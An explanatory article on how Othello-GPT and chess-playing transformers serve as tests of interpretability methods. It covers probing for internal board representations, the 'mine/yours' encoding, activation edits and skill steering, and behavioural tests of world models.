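# Othello-GPT and chess-playing transformers as tests of interpretability methods

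## Background: the games, the models and the question

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT are small neural networks trained to continue lists of board-game moves. Both are transformers, the type of network behind large language models such as ChatGPT. Neither received the rules of its game or a picture of the board, yet after training both almost always propose legal moves. They matter mainly for interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute internally. A short program can reconstruct the board after any list of moves, so researchers can check an interpretability method's findings against the true position.

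### Surface statistics or a model of the world

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text. Researchers disagree about what it learns in order to predict well. It may store only "surface statistics", meaning many correlations between words with no account of what produces them, or it may form a world model, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as an understandable model of the process behind the sequences. The difference matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data can fail on unfamiliar input.

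Kenneth Li later explained the problem with a thought experiment in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Two friends play Othello, saying nothing except their moves. A crow outside the window, which cannot see the board, begins to call out moves too, and nearly all of them are legal. The crow may have only picked up patterns in the calls, such as corner squares coming up late in a game, or it may be keeping track of the discs. Listening to more calls will not show which is true, but birdseed on the windowsill laid out like the current position would be a good clue that the crow is tracking the discs.

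"World model" has no agreed definition. Most of the Othello research starts from a modest sense of the term, in which the network has an internal representation of the state behind the data and uses that representation to make its predictions. The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* sets a stricter standard than Li and colleagues do, requiring that the representation also be abstract and take little work to use.

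Even that modest claim is hard to test on ordinary text, since nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a newspaper article. In Othello or chess, the state is the contents of 64 squares, plus, in chess, a few extra facts such as whose turn it is. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues used this in 2021 by training transformers on lists of chess moves, each written as a starting square followed by a destination square. They could give the model a starting square and tell from the destinations it predicted which piece it treated as standing there, because a knight and a bishop on the same square can reach different places. The models learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the pieces. Li and colleagues built on this work by asking what form the tracking took inside the network.

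They chose Othello because its rules and board are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, puts the number at roughly 10<sup>58</sup>, with some 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions. A training set of 20 million games covers only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

Othello has simple rules, but one move can change the colour of discs far away from it. For this reason, Nanda considers the board much harder to work out from a list of moves in Othello than in chess (*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*).

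### Othello through one opening

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc, so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's colour. All trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must move if able to trap a disc and otherwise forfeits the turn. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

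Li and colleagues use letters for the rows and numbers for the columns, so C5 lies directly above D5. At the start, White has discs on D5 and E4, and Black has discs on D4 and E5. Black moves first and can play only on C5, D6, E3 or F4. The federation's sample game starts from the mirror image of this position, so its first moves have different names.

If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5 and flips to black. White's only remaining disc is on E4, and White has three legal replies. C4 traps the black disc on D4, C6 traps D5 along a diagonal, and E6 traps E5. If White chooses C6 and Black answers with D6, the board changes as follows.

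| Position | Black discs | White discs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| After Black plays C5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 |
| After White plays C6 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| After Black plays D6 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |

The disc on D5 changes colour three times in three moves, but D5 can never appear in the list of moves because the four central squares are occupied from the start. Anyone who has only the list must work out the colour of D5 from moves on other squares.

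*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the legality of a move in Othello depends on the discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the last move. The rule combines two logical operations, AND and OR. Within a direction, a line of one or more opposing discs must start next to the new disc, have no gaps, and end at a disc of the player's own colour. Only one of the eight directions has to meet all these conditions.

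### How a transformer processes a list of moves

A transformer processes input that its designers have divided into units called tokens. In Othello-GPT each token is one move, and the vocabulary has 60 of them, one for every square except the central four. No token represents a pass, so the move list doesn't record forfeited turns. To the untrained network the tokens are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5.

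The network first replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 512 numbers that training adjusts. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which runs through all the layers at that position in the list. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it, in two stages. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write these stages, for the vector *x* at layer *l*, as

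$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}^{l}_{h}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The first stage is attention. Each layer of Othello-GPT has eight attention heads, and each head gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, weighting some more than others. The heads cannot use later moves, so the network cannot copy the move it is predicting from the rest of the game. Information about the move C5 can reach the vector for a later move only through attention.

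The second stage is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position in the sequence separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by the result. A neuron can therefore respond to a particular combination of facts, such as a white disc on one square and a black disc on another.

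After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for each of the 60 moves. Every vector computed along the way is one of the network's activations. Heads and MLPs only add to the stream, so its content at any point is a sum of their contributions, and researchers can trace a piece of information back to the component that added it.

A person following a game would update the board after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has eight layers and, like other transformers, does not feed its result for one move back into the bottom layer for the next. It cannot replay a long game one move at a time, so if it computes the board, it must do so another way.

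### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Li and colleagues trained it from random starting values on two separate collections of games. The championship set combines two online archives of 7,605 and 132,921 games between human players. They used 80% of these games for training and kept the rest for validation, which tests the model on games outside its training data. The synthetic set has 20 million training games and almost 3.8 million validation games, which a program generated by choosing legal moves at random.

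Training lowers cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the move that came next. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction gives each the same probability. After the opening move C5, for example, C4, C6 and E6 would each get one third. For the synthetic model, predicting well therefore means identifying the legal moves. The best prediction for the championship model is not uniform, because strong players avoid many legal moves.

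Li and colleagues then checked, at each step of the validation games, whether the move the model rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model, and 93.29% for an untrained network with the same design.

Li and colleagues tested whether such a low error rate came from memorising games, the simplest explanation. They built another synthetic training set of 20 million games and left out every game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on this set still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data, a result that a stored list of games could not have produced.

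Li and colleagues note one gap in the test. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may still have included some of the positions that come up after C5. In the opening shown in the table, for example, if Black had played D6 first, then White C6 and Black C5, the discs would have ended up in the same places, and that version of the game stays in the training set. This gap lends little support to memorisation, because the network receives only moves, not boards. To benefit from the overlap, it would have to treat two different lists as equivalent, which requires more than storing lists.

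The test rules out memorised games as an explanation, but the network could still pass it without representing a board. The token C5 appears later in many of the remaining games, and a network could learn many local regularities about which moves tend to become available after others.

Researchers still use the same design. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains 8-layer, 512-dimensional transformers on variants of Othello, and trains some of them on mixtures of games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) analyses a model that, like the original Othello-GPT, was trained on 20 million random games.

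### Chess-GPT

The championship model's weaker record raised a doubt about the whole approach, because most real data does not come from a random generator that covers every possibility evenly. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, saw this as a major caveat and remarked that nobody can produce computer code by sampling evenly from a tree of all programs. Karvonen suspected that the championship model had too little data, with about 112,000 training games against the synthetic model's 20 million. Human chess games are much more plentiful than human Othello games.

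Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, a public chess website. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and both use 512-dimensional vectors. The smaller model took 72 hours to train on a single graphics card.

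Chess-GPT predicts one character at a time from a vocabulary of 32 characters. Its input is standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. The notation usually omits the square the knight came from, so whether "Nf3" is legal depends on where the knights and other pieces are. Unlike Othello-GPT, Chess-GPT must also learn to spell moves and number the turns.

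The 8-layer model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. They also play reasonably well, because they learned from people who were trying to win. Karvonen had them play Stockfish 16, a strong chess program, at its weakest setting, level 0, rated roughly 1300 on the Elo scale of playing strength. With a draw counted as half a win, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger 64%. With a different limit on Stockfish's search, they scored 49.6% and 69.6%. Because the models can take in only about 92 turns of a game, Karvonen stopped each game at 90 turns and used Stockfish to evaluate the position.

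Memorising games does not explain these results either. In a random sample of 100 games the model played, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn. The high legal-move rates fit Karvonen's guess about the amount of data but do not prove it, because the game and the notation changed along with the size of the training set.

Human games pose their own difficulty because many of their positions look alike. Walker and Lyons (2026) measured the effect in *Chess-World-Model* by training several kinds of network on 10 million human games to output the exact chess position after every move. Accuracy on new human games largely stopped improving at about 18 million parameters, but on random legal games of the same length, clear differences between the networks remained even at about 43 million. A network can evidently do well on human games partly by relying on familiar positions.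 Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks received the correct board during training, so the result is not direct evidence of what Chess-GPT learned, but it is a reason to be careful with scores from human games alone.

A network can produce the same legal move from a faithful internal board or from a large enough stock of shortcuts, so researchers had to look inside the networks to tell which they used. They had to decode the board from the activations with small classifiers called probes, test whether the network uses that board by altering it and observing the predicted moves, and trace how the layers compute it from only a list of moves.

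## Decoding the board from the model's activations

To train a probe, researchers run many games through the trained network, save the activation vector after each move, and pair it with the true contents of a square. They adjust the probe's weights on most of these pairs and count its errors on the rest, without changing the network's weights. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain the information in a form that this type of probe can extract.

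### Linear and two-layer probes

Li and colleagues tried two types of probe on Othello-GPT, with a separate probe for each layer. The linear probe takes an activation vector *x* and computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

The matrix *W* turns the 512 numbers in *x* into three scores, for black, white and empty, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Each score is only a weighted sum. The nonlinear probe has a second layer:

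$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x)).$$

Here *W*<sub>2</sub> produces a set of intermediate values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*<sub>1</sub> computes the three scores from the result. The ReLU step lets the probe respond to combinations of facts.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the colours on an Othello board are not a weighted sum of the moves. Its success would therefore mean that the network had already done most of the computation, though the information could still be present if the probe failed. A two-layer probe can find more, but it may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the model, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about the original experiment.

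Li and colleagues addressed this doubt by training the same probes on a network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Probe | Random weights | Championship model | Synthetic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always outputs "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. Probes on the random network easily beat that, because some information about the moves survives random processing, and a square is occupied if its move appears anywhere in the list. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The two-layer probe's error rate fell from 25.4% on the random network to 1.7% on a trained one. If the probe had been computing the flips itself, its error rate on the random network should have been much lower than 25.4%.

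Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same synthetic model to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the view of the player to move, instead of black, white or empty. At the best layer, these probes were 99.6% accurate on 1,000 held-out games. With the black, white and empty labels, their linear probes never got above 75%, and the two-layer probes reached 98.7%.

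The opening from the previous section shows how different the two kinds of label are.

| Position | To move | C5 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| After White plays C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
| After Black plays D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

The disc on C5 stays black after Black places it, but its relative label changes every turn. The disc on D5 flips twice more and keeps the same relative label.

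To convert one kind of label into the other, a probe has to multiply. Let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let *r* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc. If +1 also stands for black and −1 for white, the absolute colour is the product *tr*. A linear probe that reads *t* and *r* can only compute a score of the form

$$s(t,r) = \alpha t + \beta r + \gamma.$$

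The score should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when *t* and *r* are both +1 or both −1, and the scores for these two cases add up to 2γ, so γ must be positive. A disc is white when *t* and *r* differ, and the scores for those two cases also add up to 2γ, so γ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

A two-layer probe has no such difficulty, since

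$$tr = \mathrm{ReLU}(t+r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t-r) - 1,$$

which takes two intermediate values. The two papers' results therefore fit together. Othello-GPT computes which discs have flipped and stores the outcome in relative form, and the two-layer probe performs the last multiplication.

A rough calculation supports this account. After *n* moves, 60 − *n* of the 64 squares are empty, an average of about 47% of the board over a full game. Suppose a linear probe with absolute labels identifies every empty square correctly and guesses the colour of the other 53% at random. It would be right 47% + 26.5% = 73.5% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached up to 79.6%, so they must predict some of the colours better than chance.

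Nanda and colleagues find the relative encoding sensible in hindsight because the game is symmetric. A legal move traps a line of "yours" between two discs of "mine", whichever color is playing. A network that uses these labels can apply the same rule on every turn, whereas with absolute labels it would need separate rules for Black and White.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The result mattered beyond Othello because it bore on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Nanda and colleagues trace the idea to 2013 work on word vectors by Tomáš Mikolov and others. If a feature is a direction, a probe can read it with a weighted sum, and so can every neuron in the later layers. Researchers can also split a linear feature into the contributions of individual heads and neurons, because the residual stream adds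 their outputs together.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a deep network could store information in tangled forms that no linear probe could read. Othello-GPT seemed to be an example until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels, and their results then became evidence for the linear representation hypothesis.

That history also exposes a weakness in the hypothesis, since a defender can always blame a linear probe's failure on the researcher's choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder", and they give an example from physics. If a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them, that neuron could count as a nonlinear representation of distance. It could equally count as a linear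 representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

The Othello case is stronger than an arbitrary relabelling, though, because a single change that depends only on whose turn it is fixed the probes for the whole board. Editing activations along the probe directions also changes the moves the model predicts, as the next section describes. Still, one small network cannot establish a general claim about how networks represent features. Nanda and colleagues leave open why linear representations emerge, but suggest that matrix multiplication may make it easy for each neuron to pick out the linear features it needs.

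Linear probes have since recovered more than the contents of squares. Nanda and colleagues trained one to detect which discs the latest move flipped, and it reached an F1 score of 97%. They used F1 because few discs flip on any one turn, so a probe could get high accuracy by always answering "not flipped." According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and the representations grew stronger with depth.

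*From States to Dynamics* shows that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing where the move traps no opposing discs, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. The paper also tests a label-free detector that measures how far the activation vector shifts from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector gives the illegal one a higher suspicion score about 68% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

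### The board and the players' skill in Chess-GPT

Each square of a chessboard has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour. Karvonen trained linear probes for these 13 classes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which Chess-GPT had seen in training. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen used one group of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

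| Model | Contents of squares | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

These scores show that the board is linearly decodable, but they cannot show whether Chess-GPT encodes pieces by relative labels rather than by colour. The turn never changes within each group of probes, so "mine" always means the same colour and the multiplication problem does not arise.

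The choice of labels may also matter less in chess, because a piece keeps its colour for the whole game, while an Othello disc can change colour many times. Training one group of probes on both players' moves, once with each kind of label, would test this.

The skill probes test whether the model estimates the players' strength, which has no equivalent in the random Othello games. Strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so estimating their strength helps the model predict moves, even though the text never states their ratings. Karvonen first trained a probe to output White's Elo rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. The gap was small partly because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude estimate would be close.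 Karvonen then tried an easier and clearer task, classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050, which produced the scores in the table.

Board accuracy peaks at layer 6 of the smaller model and reaches a similar level only at layer 12 of the larger one, while player skill is most readable at the final layer of both. Karvonen hypothesizes that the models compute the board state and candidate moves in parallel with an estimate of skill, which then influences the choice of move near the end of the network.

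### What a high score means

Accuracy per square overstates how well a probe recovers the board, because a board has 64 squares and a single error can change which moves are legal. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would get the whole board right with probability 0.996<sup>64</sup>, or about 77%. The probability would fall to 56% at 99.1% accuracy and to 33% at 98.3%, the accuracy of Li and colleagues' best two-layer probe. Real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make fully correct boards more common than these estimates. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that their probes lose accuracy towards the end of the game.

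A probe's score also needs a baseline, and the published baselines differ. Li and colleagues' probes were right about 74% of the time on a network with random weights. Nanda and colleagues report an equivalent figure of 34% to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty". The two teams evidently trained or measured this baseline differently, so one paper's probe should not be compared with the other's random network. Nanda and colleagues also report a more informative baseline of 61.8%, which comes from choosing the most common content for each square at each point in the game, without looking at the moves.

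Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of the board someone could predict from the move list without computing any flips. Garg trained classifiers on simple summaries of the moves. With only the square's position and the move number, they reached 62%. When the summary also included whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was and how long ago, they reached about 80%. This richest summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and Garg uses its score as the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board completely. The share of the remaining headroom that a probe recovers is

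$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

| Probe on Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, absolute labels | 74% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, absolute labels | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, relative labels | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe with absolute labels scores below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network has computed any flips. With relative labels, a linear probe closes nearly all of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, which is much better evidence of an internal board than the raw 99% accuracy alone.

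The nonlinear probe's 45% probably understates what the activations contain, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the probe scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' 98.3% accuracy would recover more than 90% of the headroom above the same floor. The floor itself could be higher, since Garg did not test summaries that approximate flips with rules of thumb. A probe can therefore score well above this floor even if the network only approximates the flips.

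### Shared structure among the directions

A linear probe for Othello learns 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, and treats them as unrelated. The direction for "C4 is mine" need have nothing in common with the direction for "C5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector *r<sub>s</sub>* for each square and one vector *f<sub>c</sub>* for each state. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations *x* into a matrix *B*(*x*), which links squares to states. The score for state *c* on square *s* is

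$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top}\,B(x)\,f_c.$$

The probe still takes a weighted sum of the activations, but it has to build all 192 directions from the same small set of parts. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probe's parameters. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress an ordinary linear probe to the same size, accuracy fell to 85%, so compression alone does not explain how the new probe stays accurate with fewer parameters.

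The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never saw. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns account for 54% of the variation in how similar two square vectors are, compared with 24% in a control that replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards. The probe and the statistics of Othello positions therefore explain only part of the geometry. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the directions from Nanda and colleagues' original probes also roughly form the board's grid when projected onto two dimensions.

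The result from Lee and colleagues suggests that a list of independent directions, the simplest reading of the linear representation hypothesis, can leave out real structure. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and colours separately.

### Other rules, other networks and ordinary language models

*MetaOthello* studies how one transformer learns two versions of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Another variant deletes trapped discs and has a different rule for legal moves. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square stands for another. Linear probes with relative labels can decode the board in every game.

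The researchers then compared the probe directions for normal Othello with those for each variant inside the same network, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the variant with fewer flips, the similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For the variant with scrambled tokens, it was only 0.03, as low as for random directions. But applying a single rotation to all the directions in a layer raised the similarity to 0.98, so the network had learned the same arrangement twice, in different orientations. For comparison, the best rotation between two sets of random directions gives 0.68.

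That figure is a reason for caution in reading *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025). Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They consider probes prone to spurious correlations and poor at showing how information is arranged overall, so instead of decoding squares, they aligned the final-layer activations of pairs of models and measured their similarity, which ranged from 69% to 97%. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top move in random games was illegal between 27% and 38% of the time. Similar activations in such models may reflect something simpler than the board, such as the stage of the game. The study shows that different architectures can learn Othello and end up with related representations, but it is weaker evidence for an internal board than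 probes provide.

All these networks learned from games alone. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) instead probed two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, without further training. Modenbach gave them chess games in standard notation and trained 737 linear probes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. Most pieces are rarely on any given square, so a probe could score well by always answering no. To prevent this, Modenbach selected positions so that both answers were about equally common, which puts chance at roughly 50%. The median probe was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen and 88.7% for Mistral, and the worst scored 82.5% and 76%.

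These figures are not comparable with Chess-GPT's 99.6%, because the many empty squares raise that score. They do show that models trained on general text carry linearly readable information about a chess position. It is harder to say how much of the position they compute, because chess notation states some of it directly. After the move "Nf3", for example, a knight stands on f3 until it moves or the opponent captures it. A baseline like Garg's, which uses the most recent move to each square, would separate what the models compute from what they can copy from the text.

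## Testing whether the board governs the model's moves

A probe can find information that the network never uses, because activations also contain by-products of the computation. Researchers therefore change the decoded board inside the network and check whether the predicted moves change to match the new board. They also test, without access to the activations, whether the network's moves across many sequences fit a single board.

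### Editing one square of the internal board

Suppose that after Black plays C5, a researcher alters the activations so that they represent D5 as white, but leaves the list of moves unchanged. On the altered board, White would have discs on D5 and E4, and different moves would be legal. A successful edit should make the model predict those moves.

| Board | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| True board, D5 black | C4, C6, E6 |
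| Edited board, D5 white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

C6 is no longer legal because there is no black disc on D5 to trap. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because a white disc on any of them would trap a black disc between it and D5. If the edit had no effect on the network's predictions, it would still predict C4, C6 and E6, making four errors: one false positive (C6) and three false negatives (B5, D3 and F5).

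Black's first move always leaves White with a single disc, so no legal game leads to the edited board. The network therefore cannot have learned the five moves by seeing this board in training. If it predicts them anyway, it is probably applying something like the rules of Othello to the altered board.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. They kept the weights of their two-layer probe fixed and adjusted the activation vector *x* by gradient descent until the probe reported the target board *B*′:

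$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here 𝓛 is the probe's error measured against the target board, and α is the step size. Each edit was scored by comparing the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board and counting false positives and false negatives.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with a single addition. Using their linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", they added the direction *p<sub>d</sub>* for the desired state *d* to the residual stream:

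$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,p_d.$$

| Edit | Average errors if the network ignores the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient method, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Random damage to the activations would also change the predictions, but would rarely produce exactly the moves that the altered board allows. These results are therefore strong evidence that the synthetic model uses its internal board. The success of plain vector addition also suggests that later layers use roughly the same directions as the linear probes to extract the board state.

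The test works only if the edit changes which moves are legal, so Lee and colleagues choose target boards whose legal moves differ from those of the original board. They also edit several squares at once by adding the vectors for the separate edits.

### Why researchers edit several layers

Li and colleagues edited the activations at only the latest move, but in five successive layers, up to the last. Attention heads in later layers still read from earlier positions in the move list, which hold information about the original board. In one example, the network restored a disc's original colour in the layer after the first edit, but stopped doing so when they repeated the edit in later layers.

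Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that the network corrects its computation after a disturbance, as other researchers have observed in language models.

Interventions on Chess-GPT depend less on repeated edits. In the 8-layer model, Karvonen achieved an 85.5% success rate by editing only the fifth layer, close to the best result from editing several layers. The same edit succeeded only 7.7% of the time at the first layer and 42.5% at the last.

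### Using edits to explain a prediction

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a predicted move depends on. They changed one square at a time and measured how far the move's probability fell. For the synthetic model, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a network trained on games between players trying to win.

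Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their linear methods on a model trained on human Othello games. This left open whether a network must be trained on random games to form a representation of the board that researchers can edit.

### Removing a chess piece

Karvonen tested this on 5,000 chess positions. In each, he found the piece Chess-GPT was about to move and subtracted the probe direction for that piece on its square. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they would be legal if the piece were gone. The table gives the share of legal moves for the 16-layer model.

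| | Original board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The 8-layer model improved similarly, from 41.0% to 90.4% on the altered board. An edit that only stopped the network from moving the chosen piece could also produce a gain, but the lower score on the original board suggests the edit did more. The edited network sometimes moves another piece onto the square it now treats as empty, which is legal only if the deleted piece is gone.

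The edits also affected pieces they were not meant to change. When Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, the other pawns became less distinct in the probe's output. A fixed edit strength may explain some of the remaining failures, because trying many strengths for each move and keeping one that worked raised the success rate to about 98%. That figure is an upper limit, since the search chose each strength after checking whether it worked.

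### Raising and lowering the level of play

Karvonen also edited Chess-GPT's estimate of the players' skill. He took the average activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak players. Adding the resulting vector to the network's activations should make it predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. The table gives the 16-layer model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish.

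| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The edit probably produced a large gain after random opening moves because it corrected an underestimate of the players' skill in the network's internal representation. Random opening moves resemble weak play, and Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network could apparently play better than it did, and the edit recovered part of that ability.

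### The limits of edits based on probes

A direction that works well for reading a property may work less well for changing it. Karvonen's skill edits worked better with the difference between average activations than with the probe's directions. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar compared several ways of choosing a direction in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), using a 12-layer chess transformer trained on Lichess games. They judged each edit by how much probability the network then assigned to legal moves. Edits using directions from ordinary linear probes succeeded 88% of the time.

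Edits based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) succeeded only 41% of the time. An SAE is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary. Using these features made edits worse in this chess model, although researchers had hoped they would make edits more precise. Weak edits had little effect, and edits about ten times stronger than the chosen setting made the network output nonsense.

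Even an edit that works can be hard to interpret. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies absolute pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its own king to attack, in a much larger chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Editing along the pin direction changed how the network evaluated positions, but two control experiments, one using a placebo direction for a broader concept, complicated the interpretation. The Othello edits are easier to interpret because the rules specify exactly which moves should appear and disappear. They still show only that the network can use the board in the tested positions, and it could rely on shortcuts in others.

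### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Tests on sequences alone use only the network's predictions, so they avoid the problem of choosing a direction. The simplest test counts how many predicted moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a variant of Connect-4 to show how misleading that count can be.

In their game, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of one seventh, regardless of the earlier moves. If the grid has 1,000 rows, this model proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

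Two different boards can allow the same next move, and even the same next hundred moves, before some sequence is legal on one and illegal on the other. To predict legal moves perfectly in every position, a model would have to distinguish all such boards, but it may hardly need to distinguish them to predict nearly perfectly. Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed tests that use longer continuations.

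### Compression, distinction and detours

The compression test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board, such as "C5, C6, D6" and "D6, C6, C5". The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one list, then check that every move in them also has a probability above 1% after the other list. If any move fails this check, the whole pair fails.

The distinction test takes two lists of moves that lead to different boards. Let *T* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal on the first board but not on the second, and let *M* be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first list but not after the second. Recall is the share of *T* that the model accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of *M* that is legal on the first board and illegal on the second.

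Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's scores are close to perfect, which agrees with the evidence from edits. The championship model's compression score of zero is harder to interpret. The order of moves can reveal something about the players, as Chess-GPT's skill estimates show. A good predictor of human games may therefore give the same move different probabilities after two move lists that reach the same position, even if it represents the board correctly both times. A legal but poor move could then fall below the 1% threshold after only one of the lists.

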